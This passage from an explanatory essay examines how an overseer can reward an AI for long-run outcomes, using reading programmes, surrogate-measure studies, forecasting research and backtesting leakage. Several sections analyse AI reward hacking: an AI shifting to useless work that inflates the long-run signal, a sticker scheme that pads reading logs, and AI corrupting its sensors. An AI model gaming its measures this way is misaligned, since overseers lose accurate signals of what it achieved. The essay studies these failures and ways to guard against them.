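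More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the example already assumes unlimited data. A second forecaster, trained separately on other schools, would fit the same line and make the same forecast. Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely when only one thing varies, but real decisions involve many variables, which leaves more rare combinations where a forecaster is wrong. They also prove a similar result for forecasters whose type of model can represent the truth. These forecasters usually pull uncertain estimates toward zero to avoid fitting noise, which creates consistent errors where data are scarce.

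They then tested for the problem in a simulation of refugee resettlement, where a programme assigns people to 43 locations to raise employment. In the simulation, some people and some locations had better prospects than others, but no person suited one location more than another. Every location was full, so moving one refugee somewhere better meant moving another somewhere worse, and no assignment could beat a random one. The prediction models were accurate, stable and calibrated, but they predicted employment gains of about 60% from the assignments optimised against them. Published estimates for real resettlement ranged from 22% to 75%. Some of those gains may be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind the published estimates used a method that relies on recorded outcomes to establish that its assignments did bring gains.

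The practice is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used data to recommend decisions and reported how much those decisions would improve results. All but two estimated the improvement with a predictive model. The main alternative is to use past cases in which someone happened to take the recommended action, and adjust for how likely they were to take it. Using this method for the reading programmes would require data on former pupils who had already reached thirty.

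An overseer unsure how reading affects later life could average the forecasts of several theories. Demski doubted that this would be enough. An average of several roughly right theories is still only roughly right, so a hard enough search can find its mistakes. Calibration doesn't solve this either, because an AI may find extreme actions unlike any on which the forecaster has a record. *AISC team report*, from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, similarly argues that the best-scoring actions usually lie far from those on which designers have data, so the result depends heavily on prior beliefs about how reliable the measure is.

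Another option is to limit how hard the AI searches for a high-scoring proposal. Demski discusses quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from, say, the top 10% of ordinary proposals instead of taking the highest-scoring one. This makes it less likely to pick the proposal the forecaster has overrated most, but it also gives up some of the best programmes. He liked that the AI can safely search harder when the overseer is more certain about the goal. By that rule, an AI could optimise quite hard for a programme's effect on children's reading this year, but would have to hold back when optimising for its effect on them at age thirty.

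### How much amplification helps

An amplified overseer can still count benefits that no test measures, such as pupils reading more at home. Its assistants can also read the AI's work in detail and judge how much of it was aimed at long-term results, which addresses the problem of hidden effort.

The imbalance shrinks quickly as assistants reduce the error in the long-run signal. The table shows this effect with the prior standard deviation still at 10 and the short-run error still at 2.

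| Typical error in the long-run signal | Weight on that signal | Reward for short-run effort relative to long-run effort |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.20 | 4.8 times |
| 10 points | 0.50 | 1.9 times |
| 5 points | 0.80 | 1.2 times |
| 2 points | 0.96 | Equal |

Halving the error removes most of the bias, which is a good argument for amplification when there is evidence the overseer hasn't yet used. Once the assistants have used all of that evidence, the remaining error limits how far the bias can fall.

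Wang and Huang are more pessimistic about whether evaluation can keep up. They argue that an AI's work can go wrong in more ways as it gains tools, because each pair of tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred tools form 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of interaction effects that anyone checks falls toward zero. Amplification could weaken that assumption by making checks much cheaper. But Wang and Huang count an effect as checked whenever somebody evaluates it, and an evaluation of a pupil's distant future may be mostly guesswork.

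Assistants can also defend against selection and search by examining the highest-scoring proposals most closely. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that most ways for an AI to corrupt its sensors would pass through earlier stages in which a weaker AI could recognise hints of corruption and give a low reward. Crude attempts to inflate the long-run evidence might leave similar hints. But there are no such hints when the overseer overrates a programme by honest mistake, and if the assistants are copies of one model, they will probably all overrate it too.

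For this reason, greater confidence in the long-run evidence can make the results worse. The AI described earlier can add three points to the long-run signal with each unit of useless work. When the weight on that signal is 0.20, useless work yields 0.60 per unit and real short-run work yields 0.96, so the AI improves pupils' reading this year. If assistants halve the ordinary error in the signal but don't notice the inflation, the weight rises to 0.50, useless work yields 1.50 per unit, and the AI switches to it. An overseer who looked only at test scores would at least have taught the AI to help pupils read better this year.

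## How well do early measures stand in for later outcomes?

An overseer forecasting how a reading programme will affect pupils' adult lives has to start from what can be observed within a year or so, such as test scores and how much pupils read at home. An early measure used in place of a later outcome is called a surrogate. Doctors, schools and online businesses have relied on surrogates for decades, and in some cases researchers later observed the real outcome and could compare it with the surrogate.

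### Heart drugs that worked on the wrong thing

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a large study that tested whether this would help patients live longer.

The researchers admitted only patients whose extra beats one of the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. By the early measure, the treatment had therefore already worked for everyone in the trial. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to the medical digest Journal Watch. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent,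 caused most of the extra deaths, killing 43 people on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

The researchers stopped giving both drugs but couldn't explain how they had killed people. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in the two groups, so these early signs wouldn't have warned anyone either. Only counting deaths revealed the harm, and the researchers could do that within a year because the patients were at high risk. A drug that took twenty years to do the same damage would have looked like a success for most of that time.

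### Good teaching, measured twice

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, made a similar comparison in education. They used the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Everyone taking introductory calculus sits the same exams, and each professor marks one question for the whole course, so professors can't give their own students an advantage by marking generously. Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' scores in calculus and in later compulsory courses that build on it. They also looked at how students rated the professor.

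A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' scores by about 0.05 standard deviations, both in calculus and in the later courses. But when Carrell and West ranked professors on both measures, the correlation between the rankings was −0.68, so professors who ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other. Student ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the calculus ranking and −0.31 with the ranking for later courses. The professor who ranked last for later courses ranked seventh for calculus scores and sixth for student ratings.

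The figure of −0.68 probably exaggerates the conflict. Carrell and West also estimated the covariance between the two effects directly and got −0.0004, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.15, with a confidence interval so wide that it rules out almost nothing. The rankings depend on estimates for individual professors. When a class does well or badly in both calculus and later courses, the statistical model attributes most of that shared performance to the class itself. The professor's two estimates therefore largely reflect the difference between the two results, which tends to push them in opposite directions. The study gives no sign that raising calculus scores helps students later, but its evidence that doing so harms them is weaker than the rankings suggest.

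Carrell and West could only speculate about the causes. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have spent more time on the material it tested while others taught a broader course. Students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards to make up for it.

In *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021) found a more encouraging result at the US Naval Academy, where students are also assigned to instructors almost at random. In some courses a committee marks the final exam but the instructor decides the overall grade, so they could study exam scores and grades separately. Instructors who raised exam scores also raised their students' results in the next course. Those who gave easier grades substantially lowered later results, and the harm was especially large when students considered the instructor both likeable and easy. An overseer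 would therefore have done well to reward exam scores, but badly to reward grades or popularity. However, lenient marking can't explain the results at the Air Force Academy, so the two studies seem to disagree about exams.

Insler and colleagues also cite research by Raj Chetty and others on younger children, which found that good teachers had positive effects on their pupils' work and other outcomes in adulthood. This is the closest evidence to our reading example, and it suggests that test scores can carry some information about adult life. But a teacher who raises scores may also do many other things well, and drills could raise scores by the same amount without any of those benefits.

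### AI tutors and the unaided exam

Pupils' grades on work they do with AI help are a particularly tempting surrogate, because the software can record them immediately. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how well such grades reflect learning in an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school maths students. Some practised with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and some without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI.

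| Help during practice | Practice grades compared with no AI | Unaided exam grades compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | Harm largely avoided |

Practice grades would have led a school to wrongly choose the standard chatbot over no AI, but they correctly ranked the tutor with safeguards above the standard chatbot. Because a surrogate can rank some pairs of actions correctly and others wrongly, an AI trained on it may learn both good and bad lessons. Asking the students wouldn't have solved the problem. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned.

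Newer trials show that AI help doesn't always harm unaided performance. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors built for their own courses, with 7,200 students in 55 science, technology, engineering and mathematics classes. Students learned more, as measured by assessments they took without AI. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

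A trial at the University of Maryland had a much worse result. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, released in October 2026, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, randomly choosing which instructors would add an AI study assistant to their courses. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. Across all courses, it lowered grades by 0.29 standard deviations, but this effect was only weakly significant.

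The assistant is unlikely to have caused all of this. Only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it. If the harm came entirely through them, each user's grade would have had to fall by roughly 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student nearly to the bottom of the class. Bartanen (2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*) argues that such a large effect from so little use isn't credible. He also points out that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students toward answers instead of just giving them. The university's provost told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had no clear findings, and the university has held off on a wider release.

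If the Maryland effect is real, the early measures were not misleading. Homework scores stayed flat or fell, and the drop in participation would have been visible before the final grades. With the standard chatbot, by contrast, good practice grades hid the harm.

Studies that compare users with non-users can't settle whether AI helps students learn. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths website with an AI tutor that schools in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 26,000 Chinese students. Those who used AI did about 20% worse in exams. The Arizona pupils may have used the website more because they were keener on maths, and the Chinese students may have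 turned to AI because they were struggling.

Even an unaided exam is only an early measure of whether education has served its purpose. We cannot learn from these trials whether a pupil who learned algebra from an AI will be better off at thirty.

### When a surrogate is enough

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which an early measure can fully replace a later outcome. Let S be the early measures, such as test scores and home reading, and let X be what we knew about a pupil beforehand. As before, a is the action and V is its long-run value. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states the condition in a form equivalent to

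V ⊥ a | S, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". In other words, once we know a pupil's background and early measures, finding out which programme the pupil followed tells us nothing more about how the pupil's life will go. The same condition in terms of probabilities is

P(V | S, X, a) = P(V | S, X)

If Prentice's condition holds, two pupils with the same background, test scores and reading habits have the same prospects, even if one was taught with drills and the other with whole books. An overseer can then judge the programmes without knowing how they work. If the pupil taught with books has better prospects, the early measures have missed part of the teaching's effect.

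*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates the condition into two requirements. The action's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the early measures, and no unobserved factor may influence both the early measures and the outcome.

Suppose each extra point on a reading test improves a pupil's adult outcomes by half a point. Drills raise scores by 10 points, so an overseer who looks only at scores expects a benefit of 5. But the drills also make pupils dislike reading, which lowers their adult outcomes by 8 points without affecting this year's test. The net effect is 5 − 8 = −3. Scores rose even though the drills did harm overall, because the drills also affected adult outcomes in a way the test didn't measure.

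Suppose that test scores have no effect on adult life, but that supportive parents improve both their children's scores and their adult outcomes. In past records, high scorers will do better as adults, but a programme that raises scores without changing parental support won't improve adult outcomes. An overseer who relies on those records may wrongly expect any programme that raises scores to help.

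An early measure can also mislead even when the action affects the later outcome only through that measure. Imagine that a programme raises the scores of 90 pupils by 5 points each and lowers those of 10 struggling pupils by 10 points each. The average score rises by 3.5 points. If extra points make no difference to the 90, who already read well, but each point adds 2 points of adult benefit for the 10, the average adult benefit falls by 2 points. An overseer could correct for this if they could tell which pupils were struggling, but would otherwise approve a harmful programme. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* gives a similar example from business, in which a change makes customers more active at first but leaves fewer of them in the long run.

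The heart drugs could have failed in more than one of these ways. The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, in which case suppressing them would do no good. That alone wouldn't explain why more people died, so the drugs must also have caused harm that the count of extra beats didn't reflect.

### Learning the link from old data

One early measure will rarely capture everything that matters, but several together may come closer. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for combining them. It uses old data that include both the early measures and the eventual outcome, plus a new experiment in which only the early measures are available so far.

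1. In the old data, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the early measures and people's backgrounds. Its prediction, μ(S, X) = E[V | S, X], is the surrogate index.
2. In the new experiment, randomly assign people to the new action or to a comparison group, and record their early measures.
3. Use the model to predict each person's eventual outcome.
4. Subtract the average prediction in the comparison group from the average prediction in the group that received the action. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

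For the reading programmes, suppose records of former pupils show that adult benefit rises by 0.2 for each point on a reading test and by 1 for each book a child reads at home per month. A district then tries both programmes for a year and compares them with its current lessons.

| Programme | Effect on test score | Effect on books read at home per month | Estimated long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
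| Drills | +10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Whole books | +3 | +2 | 2.6 |

The drills lead to higher test scores, but whole books score higher on the index. An overseer can use old data to learn how much weight an easily overlooked measure deserves, which can reduce measurability bias. With AI assistants, the overseer could search for many more such measures.

The method works only if the new experiment is properly randomised, Prentice's condition holds, and the link between early measures and outcome is the same in the old data as in the new experiment, which researchers call comparability. The old data need not include anyone who received the new action. This makes the method useful for judging new ideas, but side effects that only the new action has won't appear in the old data.

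Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California for which nine years of employment records already existed. They found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than those of estimates made from the actual long-term outcomes. Researchers would otherwise need about 2.4 times as many participants to get the same precision.

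The prediction is more precise because, like a forecast reward, it leaves out later luck, such as a factory closing in year seven. But it still has to be right on average. Athey and colleagues could check that six quarters were enough because they already had the nine-year record. Without such a record, someone judging a new programme would have to assume that the early measures were enough.

### Two weeks in place of two months

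The streaming company Netflix offers a much larger test, though over a shorter period. It regularly runs A/B tests, in which it randomly gives some members a changed version of the service and compares them with members who keep the old one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 of these tests, covering 1,098 altered versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used the first 14 days of data to predict the result after 63 days, then checked the predictions against the actual results.

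The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because most changes to the service had no clear effect, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have matched the 63-day results about 79% of the time. The results for changes that the company would have launched are more informative. Of the changes that looked good enough to launch after 14 days, 79% also showed a significant benefit after 63 days, and none were significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of all the changes that showed a significant benefit after 63 days.

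Zhang and colleagues concluded that faster testing at Netflix was probably worth the loss of accuracy, even though it would miss a third of the good ideas. They calculated that the company would need about 53% more two-week experiments to make up for the missed improvements, while the shorter cycle could allow up to 300% more.

The test was fairly easy, however, because the early measure was the same quantity as the outcome, recorded sooner. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls such a measure an "autosurrogate". The first 14 days also make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average, so the index already included part of the outcome it was predicting. The reading programmes have no equivalent, because no part of a pupil's life at thirty can be measured at age eight.

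The earlier model learned how a member's first two weeks relate to that member's first two months. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a different early measure, which Netflix has since derived from the effects of changes in past experiments. The researchers checked it against the company's existing measure on 123 past tests. Netflix adopted it and has computed it for 257 tests.

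The second kind of link, between a programme's effect on scores and its effect on adult lives, is closer to what an overseer needs. Children with supportive parents may both score well and do well as adults, but random assignment spreads those children evenly between programmes. Comparing the effects of many past programmes would therefore show whether those that raise scores also improve adult lives. This would require dozens of randomised trials whose pupils have already grown up.

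### A new kind of action

A surrogate index applies a pattern from past actions to a new action, so it works best when the new action resembles the old ones. The researchers at Netflix chose their 123 tests for their similarity to the future tests they wanted to judge. A developer who wants an AI to invent better ways of teaching hopes for proposals unlike earlier ones, where the index works less well.

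The chatbot experiment shows how badly an early measure can mislead. Before chatbots, pupils who solved more practice problems had usually understood more, so a model fitted to data from those classes would have learned that good practice grades predict good exam grades. It would have predicted that the standard chatbot would help pupils, but the chatbot lowered their exam grades by 17%. More data from classrooms without AI would have made the model more confident in its wrong prediction. Finding the problem required giving pupils the chatbot and then taking it away.

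An amplified overseer could do better than the model here, because it can look at the action as well as the early measures. An assistant that noticed the chatbot giving complete answers could warn that practice grades no longer reflected what pupils knew. The overseer would then have to give practice grades less weight, but it couldn't tell from old data how much less.

### A changed world

The link can also change while the action stays the same. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes comparability as the assumption that the training data and the new data share an underlying relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes. This assumption is riskier the longer the outcome takes to appear. Netflix can refit its model with results that are nine weeks old. A district that buys a reading programme for seven-year-olds in 2026 wants to know about their lives at thirty, in 2049, but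 the most recent pupils to reach thirty were seven in 2003. The district has to assume that what helped children growing up in the 2000s and 2010s will also help those growing up in the 2030s.

Suppose the job market changes so that each point on the reading test is worth 0.4 instead of 0.2, and each book read at home is worth 0.5 instead of 1. The estimated effect of the drills becomes 4.0, and that of the whole-book programme becomes 2.2. Both programmes' early results are unchanged, but the district should now buy the drills. A change in the opposite direction would strengthen the case for whole books, and the district can't tell from the 2003 records which change to expect.

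Comparing predictions with outcomes at intermediate ages would help a little. Athey and colleagues suggest using additional observed outcomes to check the method's assumptions, and a district could test whether first-year measures correctly predict how well pupils read at twelve. If they don't, they are unlikely to predict outcomes at thirty reliably. The relationship may also hold at twelve and fail later, because employers will not yet have had a chance to affect it.

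### An AI that optimises the early measures

Suppose an AI now designs reading programmes and earns reward according to the index. It finds that giving pupils a sticker for each book they report reading at home adds five books a month to their reading logs, although they read no more. This earns 5 points on the index, almost twice as much as the real whole-book programme. In the old records, longer logs meant that children had read more, because nobody had given them a reason to exaggerate. The AI has learned to change the early measure without changing the outcome, which violates Prentice's condition. Training chatbots on users' immediate ratings creates the same kind of distorted incentive.

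Businesses face a milder version of this problem. *Evaluating for the long term* describes how companies use a single measure, often based on surrogates, to decide whether a change has succeeded. Employees who know the measure have a reason to look for changes that raise it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares measures a company could optimise when choosing which customers to target. After the first month of data, the surrogate index gave estimates of the effect on revenue indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing customers by directly optimising revenue over the first one to six months produced no detectable improvement over the company's existing approach. An early measure can therefore contain enough information to predict the outcome and still be a poor target if the company uses it without first learning how it relates to that outcome.

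The people behind the good results at Netflix were also trying to improve the service, so a surrogate can remain reliable under some optimisation. But they produced only 1,098 versions, far fewer than an AI may try in training.

The sticker scheme is easy to see once someone looks for it, so assistants could protect the overseer by reading the proposal and asking how it would raise each early measure. An overseer who asked the same question about the heart drugs beforehand would probably have learned only that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, since the researchers couldn't explain the extra deaths even after counting them.

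## How far ahead can people and AI systems forecast?

People and AI systems can forecast many events a few weeks or months ahead much more accurately than simple rules can. Evidence about forecasts of twenty years or more is scarce and mixed. In the best study so far, experts' forecasts were still much more accurate than a simple rule after 25 years on one subject, but barely more accurate on another. An overseer judging how a reading programme will affect pupils' adult lives needs a forecast of about this length, and almost nobody has a track record of making them.

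### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives the book programme a 90% chance of success, there are two possible scores:

- The programme succeeds: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- The programme fails: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

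Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so exaggerating doesn't help. The squared errors in the earlier example about teachers were also Brier scores.

Whether a score is good depends on the questions. If 2% of the countries on a list acquire nuclear weapons within five years, anyone who answers 0% for all of them scores 0.02 without knowing anything about nuclear weapons. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with baselines. One baseline is to predict that nothing will change, and another is to predict the base rate for every case, meaning the share of cases in which the event happens.

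### Old predictions that nobody can score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been, to judge how far the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy should rely on such forecasts. He found little useful evidence.

Many old predictions are too vague to score. For example, people could argue about what would count as the "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" forecast in 1964 to exist by 2000. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers found two sources with different figures for the true number, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

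Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we can't compare their confidence with their accuracy. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence, but not for someone who claimed 90%. Without a baseline, we also can't tell whether a long list of correct predictions contains only easy ones. Few of the exercises included a plan to check the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

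Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems. But most forecasts in one of Tetlock's two large projects were for events only one to six months away, and the 25-year forecasts in the other had not yet resolved.

### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that finished resolving in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Some participants specialised in the subject, and the rest were highly educated people from other fields.

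The study used slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, since nobody expects them to predict who will be president in 25 years. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the true frequency of each kind of event, which nobody could have known in advance. The table gives the average Brier scores.

| Subject and horizon | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
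|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with the horizon, partly because rare events become more likely over longer periods and so harder to rule out. Comparing a forecaster's error with that of the base-rate rule is therefore a better guide to skill. At 25 years, specialists in nuclear weapons still had only half the rule's error. They had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons in that time and 9% to the others, while non-specialists had given 52% and 13%.

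Specialists were no better than anyone else at forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb relies on well-understood engineering principles, whereas political science has found fewer principles that explain why borders change. Forecasting how a childhood reading programme affects a career seems more like forecasting border changes.

The result for nuclear weapons is less secure than it looks. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and each counted several times because the specialists made forecasts about it at several horizons and mostly in both years. The significance tests treated all 126 combinations of candidate, year and horizon as separate cases, which greatly overstates the evidence from three events. Tetlock and colleagues admit other weaknesses, including small samples and rushed answers, with specialists spending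 about a minute on each country.

Both groups were well calibrated on both subjects. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came almost entirely from distinguishing the countries that would acquire them from those that wouldn't. An overseer needs this skill too, because an AI can't learn which districts a programme suits from forecasts that are only well calibrated.

Some errors in long-range forecasts are arithmetic mistakes that an assistant could correct. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more usually raised their estimates for later dates by less than this formula implies. People could make the same mistake about reading. If 3% of the pupils who still read for pleasure stop each year, about half will have stopped after 23 years, which few people would guess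 from the yearly figure.

Averaging several people's forecasts also helped, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues think this is because disagreements that far ahead are mostly noise. An amplified overseer could easily average many assistants' forecasts, although copies of one model would share many of their errors.

More forecasters can't make up for having only one history to test them against. In 1997, specialists in nuclear weapons gave an average of 5% to a nuclear war within ten years, and other forecasters gave 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Nobody can tell whether the risk was tiny or war was avoided by luck.

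Later evidence on human forecasting covers shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts made in 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Specialists did about as well overall as superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests.

### AI systems have caught up over short periods

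The same institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about future events and scores their answers as the outcomes become known. Some questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and these more often require judgment about one-off events.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated that the two would draw level in November 2026. By July 2026, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

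The highest-ranked system, from Cassi AI, works rather like an amplified overseer. It breaks a question into subquestions, searches for current information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before the system produces a final probability.

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also points out that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

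Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. A contest with up-to-date human forecasts answers the first one. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, so the best people may keep a small advantage.

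All of this evidence concerns short periods. A new system enters ForecastBench's preliminary ranking about ten days after it submits its forecasts and the main ranking after 50 days, so its first scores can only reflect questions that resolved within that time. The Metaculus contests also use short-term questions. Pupils who start a reading programme at seven will turn thirty 23 years later, almost 170 times as long as the wait for the main ranking.

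Training on resolved questions doesn't easily extend how far ahead a model can forecast. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on news events, using outcomes a few days to several weeks away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes one difficulty. If a model trains on a question about who won an election, it gains a strong clue about who won the earlier primaries. Developers can avoid this by putting the questions in date order, but the model then always learns about events soon after the last ones it saw, which is poor practice for predicting events much further ahead.

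### Tests on past events can give away the answer

One way to test long-range forecasting without waiting decades is backtesting, in which developers ask a model to forecast from a past date and compare its answers with what has happened since. This works only if the model has no information about events after that date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways it could have such information.

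Testing a model only on questions that have already resolved can give away the answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher includes the question in such a test in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one test set were trivial for anyone who knew that they had already resolved.

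Search engines reveal answers too, even when researchers restrict them to old pages. Site owners edit pages without updating the dates, and today's ranking methods reflect what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Wuhan using only pages dated before December 2018, the results featured its Institute of Virology, which became a major topic only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

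The model may also have read about the outcome during training, and a vague trace of the answer is enough to distort its score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, represent a leaked forecast as

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

where w is the share of the answer that the model absorbed. The forecast's error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w and its Brier score by (1 − w)². If a programme succeeded and an honest forecast would have been 60%, a model with w = 0.5 says 80%, and its score falls from 0.16 to 0.04. Half a memory gives it three quarters of the advantage of a perfect one.

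Researchers often test whether a model has memorised answers by checking whether it does better on questions that resolved before its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie show that such a difference is weak evidence of memorisation. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, probably because their knowledge was less out of date for those.

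Zhang and Stadie compare the model with another whose training ended earlier, or look for a sudden change in accuracy at the date when the model's training ended. Five models would have looked suspicious under the usual check, but Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in them at the dates they tested. Backtests can therefore be informative when researchers have a suitable comparison.

Leakage is one reason to prefer results from live tests. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, months before the institute reached that conclusion about other systems. But *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that this result came from a backtest on two rounds that had already resolved, and that 1.65% of the search results contained leaked information. The system's live test covered only 64 prediction markets, too few to tell whether it forecast better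 or worse than the market.

Backtesting is harder for the reading programmes, because a fair test of a 23-year forecast that has already resolved would need a model trained on nothing written after 2003. Every current model's training data covers the following two decades, including how the job market changed. Developers could train a new model only on older text, but Zhang and Stadie warn that such a model can be too outdated to stand in for the one under test. A good result would show that forecasting from 2003 was possible, but not that today's overseer can forecast from 2026.

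### One more day of warning

Weather forecasts have gained roughly one day of range per decade, so a four-day forecast is now about as good as a three-day forecast was ten years ago. Some of the gain came from better observations, but faster computers and better models also extract more from the measurements. Amplification similarly aims to help an overseer forecast better from the information already available, without waiting for the outcome.

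However, a decade of work extends weather forecasts by only one day, and the atmosphere itself limits further gains. Tetlock and colleagues note that tiny errors in the starting measurements can completely change a weather simulation within weeks. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for forecasting the effects of a reading lesson.

Weather forecasters also learn quickly from their mistakes. Somebody who issues a three-day forecast every day gets about 8,400 results in 23 years, and most of them arrive early enough to improve later forecasts. A district waits all 23 years for its first result about pupils at age thirty. Trying the programme in a thousand districts would produce more results, but they would all arrive together and reflect the same 23 years of history. If an economic boom helped good readers more than usual, it would do so in every district.

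### When the pace of change shifts

Skilled forecasters can also fail over short periods if the world changes faster than they expect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what forecasters had predicted. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

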